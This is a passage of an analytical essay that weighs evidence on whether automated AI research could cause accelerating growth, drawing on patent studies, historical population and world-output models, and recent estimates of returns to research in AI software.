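Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so if something other than a shortage of ideas holds growth back, they will wrongly attribute the slowdown to research. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of seed companies that keep developing better varieties that farmers don't buy, perhaps because trying a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate, and the seed research would look unproductive.

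*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. It links American patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021, to measure how much research goes into each patent and how patents relate to growth. Because patents vary greatly in value, it also counts "breakthrough" patents and citations by other firms. A breakthrough patent's text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it.

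Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their starting level, and citations per dollar also rose. Breakthroughs per dollar climbed steeply during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended higher than they began. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than skilled wages. They consider this the cautious choice, and if skilled wages rose faster than prices, patents per effective researcher rose by even more.

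Publicly listed companies, by contrast, produced fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, much as earlier studies had found. But their share of all patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30%. The listed companies that Bloom and colleagues studied have therefore become a less complete sample of American invention.

Fort and colleagues also found that, in the late 1970s, a 10% increase in a particular firm's research was associated with about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it was associated with more than 4.5%. Patents still rose by a smaller percentage than research, so returns within a firm were diminishing, but less than before. After adjusting for the amount of research, the average number of patents per firm showed a clear long-run decline in only two of the 18 versions of the analysis.

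They also found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster raised their sales per worker faster, and that this link became stronger. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose patent stock grew ten percentage points more over the five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker over the same period. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that patents did not account for rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily.

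The table shows the total sales growth of patenting firms in some of these periods and how much of it the analysis attributes to patents and to changes in employment. The last column includes the contributions of firm size, firm age and everything that affected all firms at once.

| Period | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | From other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1987 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
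| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2% | −5% | −3% |
| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2% | 5% | −1% |

Patents account for about 27% of these firms' growth over the forty years. Fort and colleagues do not establish why the rest of the growth slowed. One possibility they raise is that firms have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas. Asterisk likewise attributes the slowdown to markets, citing evidence that productive firms no longer win customers from less productive ones as readily as they used to.

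### Whether patents overturn the older finding

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In Jones's equation, if λ is 1, a constant number of new ideas per researcher means that β is also 1, so percentage growth slows unless research effort rises. In Romer's model, β is 0, so ideas per researcher should rise in proportion to the stock of knowledge. A 1.5-fold increase in patents per research dollar lies between these two cases. If the stock of patents tripled over the same period, for example, β would be about 0.6.

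That would be a milder form of diminishing returns, with r at about 1.6, above the threshold for acceleration. On this evidence, ideas do get harder to find in the sense that matters for exponential growth, but much more slowly than a β of 3.4 for the whole economy suggests. Fort and colleagues accept part of this, noting that more research producing more patents does not guarantee a higher growth rate of ideas.

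The estimate is reliable only if a patent represented the same amount of progress in 1980 and in 2015. Firms protect many inventions as trade secrets, and changes in the law or business strategy can alter how many patents they seek for each invention. Citations and breakthroughs help correct for this, but both measure influence on later patents rather than practical benefit. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen.

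Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become trivial, their link with growth would have weakened. This is good evidence against a collapse in quality, but the link is measured by comparing firms with one another. A patent that helps its owner only by taking sales from a rival would strengthen the link without adding to total growth. If each idea now helps other firms less than it used to, the cause may be markets, as Fort and colleagues suspect, or narrower ideas.

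The patent evidence also can't explain the results where Bloom and colleagues measured technology directly. Weak competition might stop a better product from winning customers, but it does not change how many transistors engineers can fit on a chip. The study of patents is therefore a good reason to distrust the very high β for the whole economy and the results for companies more than the results for chips or cancer. It does not show that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially.

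### How typical chips are

Diminishing returns to research are nearly universal in the economic data. In the table of cases, only the wide measure of cotton research shows rising research productivity over the full period. Steady exponential progress from a fixed amount of AI research would be an exception to this strong pattern.

β ranges from 0.2 for chips to 7.2 for corn. If a technology did all its own research and λ were 1, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before with the β of chips, but more than five times as long with the β of the American economy. Among the technologies that Bloom and colleagues measured directly, only chips have a β clearly low enough for growth to accelerate. A forecaster who knew nothing else about AI should therefore expect an r below 1.

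Research productivity fell by between 3% and 10% a year in most cases, while the growth rates of the technologies varied much more, from about 1% a year for wheat yields to 35% for transistor counts. Since β is the rate of decline in research productivity divided by the technology's growth rate, it is low mainly where a technology improved quickly. AI has also improved quickly, so chips are a better comparison than wheat. But the amount of AI research has grown very fast too, which raises β, so only direct estimates for AI software can show where AI's β falls in the range.

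Part of the spread in β comes from the choice of units. A thousandfold increase in transistors on a chip may raise the whole economy's productivity by a few per cent. Research on chips can therefore have a β of 0.2 while the economy has a β above 3. If machine intelligence responds to better software as weakly as the economy responds to better chips, a low β based on a technical measure would be misleading.

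This base rate also comes from few cases, which Bloom and colleagues chose because good data existed. The four crops have much in common, and the economy as a whole includes all the other cases.

None of the technologies in these cases supplied its own researchers. The economy comes closest, because higher output can pay for more research. But researchers' wages rise with incomes, and a budget that grows only as fast as wages cannot pay for more researchers. The 23-fold increase in American research effort came from a larger workforce and from spending a larger share of output on research. The historical cases are therefore evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find, not examples of self-improvement that failed to accelerate. A sceptic can still fairly use them to argue that r for AI may be below 1.

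## How long accelerating growth has lasted in the past

World population is the closest historical parallel to a technology that supplies its own researchers. Unlike chips and seeds, people do research, and for thousands of years better technology fed more people, who came up with more inventions. Population growth accelerated until the 1960s.

### The doomsday curve

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a professor of cybernetics, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* whose title gave the date on which world population would approach infinity: Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his students reasoned that people might do better in larger numbers, because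 they can communicate and cooperate. They let the growth rate depend on the size of the population and used the data to estimate how strongly. Their curve was:

Population in billions = 179 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before doomsday. The statistical margin of error on the doomsday date was five and a half years.

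13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the article with him and describes it as a joke with a serious purpose in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth themselves before finite resources limited it, and he thought extrapolation fails in systems that can regulate themselves.

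The joke forecast was nevertheless more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which kept underestimating growth. The table compares the curve with the actual population. The last figure comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
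| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion (1 January) | 8.3 billion (October) |

Population fell behind the curve around 1993, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) notes, but the acceleration had ended long before. Growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and slipped to 1.8% in the 1980s. To follow the curve, it had to pass 1.9% in 1975 and reach 2.4% by 1985. Population started ahead of the curve, so it stayed ahead for almost two decades after its growth rate became too low. A 1987 follow-up in *Science* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether an acceleration is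 continuing, since the level can stay on trend for years after the growth rate has started to fall.

The acceleration ended because fertility stopped rising with income. For most of history, when people produced more food, more of their children survived, and the larger population pushed incomes back down. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, incomes rose and stayed up, and richer families chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and his students recommended.

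Thorstad rightly uses this case as a warning against projecting fast growth into the future. The narrow margin of error measured only how well the curve fitted the past, not the chance that families would start to behave differently. Thorstad adds that the acceleration had a fairly modest effect on total population in the end. That is true since 1960, as population has not quite tripled. But between 10,000 BC and 1960, population grew about 750-fold, or between nine and ten doublings, and its growth rate rose about 450-fold.

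### The case that acceleration is normal

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built an economic model that explains von Foerster's curve. Kremer assumes that everyone is equally likely to invent something and that an invention costs the same however many people use it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumes that technology limits population, because population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed low level. These assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size.

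The model still predicts accelerating growth if ideas get harder to find. In one version, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, which is a β of 1. If land receives a third of income, as Kremer roughly assumes, doubling technology can support eight times as many people on the same land, and the extra inventors more than make up for the harder ideas. By the same arithmetic, growth would accelerate at any β below 3. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the modern American economy range from about 2.5 to 3.4, so some are below 3 and some are above.

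Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population until recent decades. He also compared societies that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most people, was the most densely populated and technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The model predicts this order. However, four cases are very few, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

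The economist Robin Hanson (2000) drew a different picture from similar data, fitting estimates of world product, the total output of the world economy, with a sequence of exponential "growth modes". World product doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world product by a few hundred before the next one took over. If the pattern holds once more, the next mode will have a doubling time measured in days. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* quotes a later passage in which Hanson expects this mode to arrive within about seventy years and to double the economy every 7 to 16 days.

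Hanson's forecast is based on two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which are too few to establish a pattern. In his model, growth is steady within each mode and accelerates only when one mode replaces another.

The most careful statistical treatment is by David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 with an equation that, in simplified form, is:

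Growth rate = s × (world product)^B + δ + random shocks

Here s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data. Roodman treated history as one of many paths the economy might have taken, in which a plague or a drought could delay later growth by centuries. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy makes the first term in the equation 46% larger. In the model's projections, the median year in which world product becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

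Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroys something the economy needs. He does not believe output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics.

The model has overpredicted growth in recent decades. Vinding points out that growth from 1600 to 1970 was nearly always in the upper part of the range the model predicts, while growth since 1980 has been in the lower part and has generally fallen further over time. World product grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has more than quadrupled since, so with a B of 0.55 growth should by now have passed 10% a year. But Roodman's figures imply an average of about 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. The tiny probability of no explosion, like von Foerster's narrow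 margin of error, holds only if the process stays the same.

Roodman's theoretical argument is more persuasive than his date. In standard growth models, if some output is reinvested in every input, including people and ideas, growth almost never settles at a steady rate. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. On this view, the steady growth of the richest countries over the last two centuries needs explaining. Jones's explanation, that growth ultimately depends on population growth, doesn't fit the American record well, because population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing by about 1.7% a year. A rising share of Americans going into research explains part of this, but that share can't rise forever.

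### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, replied to this argument in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the data from before modern times are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If growth speeds up whenever the economy gets bigger, another acceleration is due or even overdue. But if each jump had its own cause, the next one needs a new cause, and the growth curve can't be used to predict when that will come.

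Kremer's population figures show the problem when one groups them into long periods.

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 million | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.2% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.5% |
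| 1850–1950 | 1.2 billion | 0.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Between 5000 BC and AD 1500, population grew 85-fold, but its growth rate rose by little more than half, with a long slump in the first millennium AD. If the growth rate had been proportional to population, it would also have risen 85-fold. Nearly all of the acceleration came in two bursts, one around the spread of farming and one after 1500. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay on the doomsday curve Nautilus reports, points out that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the trend since the start of farming would have expected population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

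This looks more like a series of jumps than smooth acceleration, but the population figures are too uncertain to be sure. Von Foerster's curve implies about 95 million people in AD 1, while Kremer's source gives 170 million. If the lower figure is right, the population grew 0.10% a year over the next thousand years instead of 0.04%, and the slump in growth mostly disappears.

The studies that find acceleration also share much of their data. Kremer took most of his figures before 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for everything before 1500. The estimates of world product are even weaker. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, had no records of income for most of history,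 so he inferred income from population growth, using a relationship that held between about 1850 and 1950. His early figures for the economy are therefore largely derived from population figures, so acceleration in both series counts as only one piece of evidence.

Some economists also find jumps in the last few centuries, for which the data are better. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity fits a straight line that became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these dates, the percentage growth rate falls. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts of productivity also fit straight lines better than exponential growth.

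Garfinkel's objection seems right about the shape of the curve and the date. But it is compatible with most of Kremer's mechanism, because larger populations could produce more inventions and still affect growth in bursts. Growth is also far faster now than it was in 5000 BC.

### Tests for an approaching economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of acceleration in modern statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, he asked what American data should look like if computers were about to make economic growth explode. For that to happen, information technology has to replace other inputs easily enough that it comes to dominate the economy. He derived seven tests, and five of them failed:

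- Productivity growth had slowed down instead of speeding up.
- Wages were not growing faster.
- Capital was not growing ever faster relative to output.
- Spending had not shifted toward the products whose prices were falling fastest, so cheaper computing was not taking over the economy.

The fifth failed test was similar to these. The other two tests passed because capital received a rising share of national income and information technology made up a rising share of all capital. Nordhaus calculated that even if these trends continued, a singularity was unlikely before about 2100.

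These are good tests of whether growth was already accelerating across the economy, and they showed that it was not in the mid-2010s. They are less useful as a forecast. The 2100 date assumes that the two slow trends will continue at the same speed, and at least one has probably changed, because the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year since 2023. Rerunning the tests on current data would be worthwhile.

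They also measure something different from the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad sets aside claims about economic growth as weaker claims that deserve separate study. AI systems could improve at an accelerating rate inside a few companies for some time before national productivity figures changed. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence against an economic explosion than against a software intelligence explosion.

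### Single technologies

The clearest evidence of accelerating growth in a technology comes from computing and communications. In 2011 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject the hypothesis that progress had been exponential, but not the hypothesis that doubling times had been getting shorter. On this evidence, Moore's law is the recent part of a longer trend in which growth had been accelerating for a century.

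As with population, a record of slow growth followed by faster but steady growth will also fail a test for a constant rate. In a 2007 history of computing, Nordhaus found a sharp break of this kind around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Research effort also rose after the war, so doubling times could have shortened simply because more people were working on the problem. Nagy and colleagues measured progress but not the research behind it, so their study can't show whether computers helped speed up their own improvement.

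Nagy and colleagues asked whether such trends could last, and some have not. The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they carry out each second, rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004 and has less than doubled since. Vinding shows that the speed of the 500th-fastest supercomputer grew exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010 and more slowly after that, and that the combined speed of the top 500 fell below its old trend from about 2013. Other technologies are close to a physical limit. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90% of the energy they receive into motion, so they can never become ten times as efficient.

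This is the usual logistic, or S-shaped, curve. But the curve for one design is often a poor guide to progress on the task it performs. Calculating machines went from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, and progress continued each time because a new design replaced one that was nearing its limits. The physical limit on computing is also remote. The physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle be about forty orders of magnitude more powerful than an ordinary one, a gap that would take roughly 250 years to close at the pace of Moore's law. Engineering and cost will surely stop progress long before then, but the physical limit is no reason to expect progress to stop soon.

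People are also bad at recognising when a curve has started to level off. The computation used to train the largest AI models kept growing rapidly after 2018, by a very large factor, although Vinding wrote that this growth did not appear to have continued. Demographers in the 1960s kept expecting a slowdown in population growth that had not yet begun. The chip industry's own 2016 roadmap was also too pessimistic. Sceptics are almost certainly right that growth will eventually level off, but that prediction is of little use without some idea of the level.

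### Which past cases resemble AI that improves AI

Each of these records suggests a different base rate for accelerating growth, because each resembles self-improving AI in a different way.

| Record | Similarity to self-improving AI | Main difference | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single technologies | Researchers improve a product and use up the easy ideas | People did nearly all of the research | Fast growth for a time, then a slowdown or a new design |
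| The world economy and its population | Progress supported more inventors, who made more progress | New people take about twenty years to raise | Growth became much faster over thousands of years, unevenly, then stopped accelerating |
| Bacteria and other organisms | They copy themselves wherever they find resources | The copies are no better than the originals | Exponential growth until resources ran short |

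The last row matters because much of the case for rapid progress relies on the ease of copying AI systems. Bacteria copy themselves very quickly, yet under ideal conditions they grow only exponentially, and in a dish they soon run out of food. Copying alone would increase the number of AI researchers only until they filled the available chips. AI resembles the human economy more than a colony of bacteria in that its growth can keep accelerating only if the copies also improve the technology that supports them, as people did in Kremer's model.

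History arguably contains no example of what Bostrom describes. Human population growth accelerated for about twelve thousand years, but peaked at only about 2% a year. Past accelerations have also tended to end for reasons that nobody could have found in the earlier data, so a good fit to recent AI progress would be weak evidence that the trend will last.

A proponent can fairly claim that growth has kept accelerating at least once, through nine or ten doublings of population, in the one case where progress produced more researchers. The acceleration plausibly stopped because people no longer used extra income to have more children, so the number of inventors stopped growing with the economy, and not because people ran out of ideas. AI could restore that link, because a company can spend extra income on chips and run more AI researchers on them, without the twenty years it takes to raise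 a person.

This seems to be the best historical argument for acceleration, and it is stronger than any of the fitted curves. But it also shows where the process could fail again. In 1960 fertility was easy to overlook because it had kept pace for all of recorded history. An AI loop depends on chips, electricity and experiments, and any of these might stop keeping pace too.

Even if the economy is the right comparison, the estimated chance of another great jump in growth depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of the economy. There have been two such jumps in about 12,000 years, which suggests a chance of roughly 2% in any given century. Hanson counts in doublings, and in his model each growth mode lasted for about eight of them. The world economy now doubles about every 19 years, so by his method the chance of a new jump within a century is about one in two. His method assumes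 that growth itself causes the next jump, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that assumption.

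## Returns to research in software and AI

Whether AI progress would feed on itself depends largely on the return to research (r) in AI software. r is about 5 for chips, but well below 1 for most crops and for the American economy. Several researchers have tried to estimate it for software since 2024, and most of their central estimates lie between 1 and 2, not far above the level at which progress would accelerate once AI did all the research.

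### Dividing one growth rate by another

Researchers usually estimate the returns to software research as they do for chips, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have grown at a roughly steady rate for long enough, because effort is then growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

When growth isn't steady, the method can put r on the wrong side of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the example of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing later versions needed to play as well as earlier ones. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes. Between 2013 and 2024 efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives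 an r of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's equation to all 255 measurements of efficiency, r was 0.83.

The simple division gives the wrong answer here because not all of the progress came from growth in testing. Stockfish would have kept improving for years even with a constant number of tests, though more and more slowly. With the fitted values (λ of 0.39 and β of 0.48), testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. Much of the observed 55% growth was fast early progress that could not last.

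For AI, dividing the growth rates too soon could instead make r look too low, because efficiency takes time to respond when research effort speeds up. Leading AI companies have hired very quickly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Companies also hire more researchers when a field looks promising, so progress may cause hiring as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate these effects in chess and did not find one. They also reanalyzed the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole American economy. Research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that the yearly figures could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. The resulting estimate of r, about 0.25, is reliable only for someone who already believes that research drives productivity.

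### Estimates for chess, vision and language models

Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the speed of progress in each of four other kinds of software. They combined it with the number of people who had published papers on the subject and with broad prior assumptions about λ and β. Some of the inputs are very rough. For SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, they assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, based on Moore's law and a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

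*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that r is probably high enough for a runaway feedback loop and estimates it at between 1 and 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, made separate estimates for language models and computer vision, again by counting published authors. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI made the most recent estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

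| Source | Software | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
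| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Growth of research inputs | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | – | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Authors of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff of AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

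The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. The ranges from Ho and Whitfill, and the other four from Erdil and colleagues, are 90% intervals. Most of these ranges include values both above and below 1.

These estimates share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Ho worked on both the chess study and the later estimates for language models. Three of the rows concern computer vision, where progress has been fast and well documented.

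If r is in this range, progress could speed up greatly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages Ho and Whitfill's results over three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If AI did all the research and there were no other bottlenecks, each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

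That date depends on λ and β separately, and the data barely constrain either. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues give an interval for λ of 0.3 to 6. A λ of 1.4 is also hard to believe, since duplicated work should keep it below 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years if λ were 1 and more than three and a half if it were 0.5.

### How fast AI software improves

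Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement in AI that extra computing power does not explain, much as economists infer total factor productivity. For example, if a new system gets the same score as an old one after training with a third of the computing power, software efficiency has tripled. Any error in estimating computing power therefore also distorts the estimate of software progress.

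Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency almost tripled each year. Their 95% interval was wide, from less than twofold to about sixfold a year.

Estimates that include newer systems are higher. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues put the doubling time at about 4.5 months, or sixfold growth a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year by Ho, and another of 3.5-fold by Whitfill and colleagues.

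The estimates in this sequence measure different things, so they don't show that software progress has accelerated. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The tenfold figure covers everything developers do to get more out of a given amount of computing power, including later training.

The newer estimates are also based on less evidence, because data on the computing power behind models released since 2024 are scarce, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. If outsiders overestimate that computing power, they underestimate software progress, and vice versa.

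All these estimates concern the cost of training an AI system, but the number of systems a company can run as researchers depends on the cost of using them. The price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level chosen. These figures overstate software progress because chips also became cheaper and companies changed their profit margins. Developers can also make a model cheaper to use by spending more on its training, which offsets some of the saving.

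Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of cheaper hardware from the prices of models that anyone can download. They found that efficiency on a test of graduate-level science questions had grown 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Tadepalli considers this the right kind of measure for predicting an explosion, but notes that it covers few models and less than two years.

### Whether computing power is the real input

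For the other half of the calculation, research effort, Tadepalli uses the number of employees at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. But those companies also bought far more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. If the experiments produced much of the progress, counting only staff understates the growth in research effort and makes r look too high.

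One can count both researchers and computing power by weighting each input by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company would shift its budget toward computing power if an extra dollar there bought more progress than an extra dollar of salaries. If companies get this balance about right, an input's share of spending shows how much a 1% increase in it adds to research effort.

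Ho and Whitfill put the share of computing power at about two-thirds. Spending on it grew 3.7-fold a year, or 1.9 doublings, while OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold, or 1.2 doublings. Research effort therefore grew by:

(2/3 × 1.9) + (1/3 × 1.2) = about 1.7 doublings a year

The table shows how this changes r for different estimates of efficiency growth. The two columns on the right divide the yearly doublings of efficiency by Tadepalli's more exact figures, 1.24 for staff alone and 1.66 for staff and computing power.

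| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | r, staff only | r, staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's average of four sources | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cost of using downloadable models | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6.3-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |
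| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Including computing power in the calculation lowers every estimate of r by about a quarter, which brings the lower estimates below 1 but not the two most recent ones. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar method and get an r of 1. They assume that staff, computing power for experiments and efficiency all tripled each year, so the spending shares don't affect the result.

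These estimates of r leave out the computing power that companies use to run AI systems as researchers, because its share of spending was probably still small. But this use of computing power is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Research effort is therefore no longer growing steadily, so dividing growth rates will be a poor way to estimate r from current data.

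Counting computing power as a research input may also raise the threshold that r has to pass. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so better software adds AI researchers but may not allow more experiments. If researchers account for only a third of research effort, doubling their number raises effort by a third of a doubling, and r would have to be above 3. None of the values in the right-hand column is that high. But if better software also halves the computing power each experiment needs whenever it doubles the number of researchers, effort doubles and the threshold is 1 again.

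There is also an error in the other direction. AI companies learn from one another and from universities, so the growth of a few leading companies probably overstates the growth of the research behind their progress. Research and engineering staff in the field as a whole grew by only about 23% a year, much more slowly than at the leading companies. Dividing Tadepalli's average efficiency growth by that figure gives an r of more than 4. The same problem arose with chips, where Intel's research grew 347-fold while the industry's grew 18-fold, and the industry figure was the better measure.

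The value of r for AI software is probably above 1 when research effort is measured in people, but that may not be enough to keep growth accelerating if experiments limit progress.

### Gains that depend on scale or on data

Estimates of r come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some improvements in software may have worked only because of that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones.

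A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is only 9% a year. If this were the only kind of software progress possible on a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1 and there would be no software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would then help only once companies had bought enough chips to take advantage of them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which an AI system's capability is its computing power multiplied by the smaller of its algorithms' quality and its computing power. With computing power of 100, better algorithms raise capability until their quality reaches 100 and capability is 10,000. Further improvements then do nothing until the company adds chips.

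But the 9% figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. Developers expected more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look mainly for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they or their AI systems would look for ways to get more out of smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much they would find. A stock fixed at its 2026 level would also be enormous by 2012 standards, so many methods that need large scale would still work.

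Some apparent progress in algorithms may really be progress in data, and Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of it is. Developers have learned to filter out poor text, and they spend a great deal on material for later stages of training, such as problems with answers that a computer can check. Filtering seems to give a one-time gain. Spending on data is also a research input, but the estimates of r leave it out, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any figures for it. If it has grown faster than the inputs the estimates include, r is lower than estimated.

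A lack of data matters less for an intelligence explosion in fields where AI can produce the data itself. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results, so better models can produce better data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* contrasts these fields with biology, where useful feedback may require slow and costly work in the real world. Since much of AI research is programming, a lack of data is more likely to limit how many fields an explosion reaches than to prevent one in AI research.

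### Two conditions for an explosion

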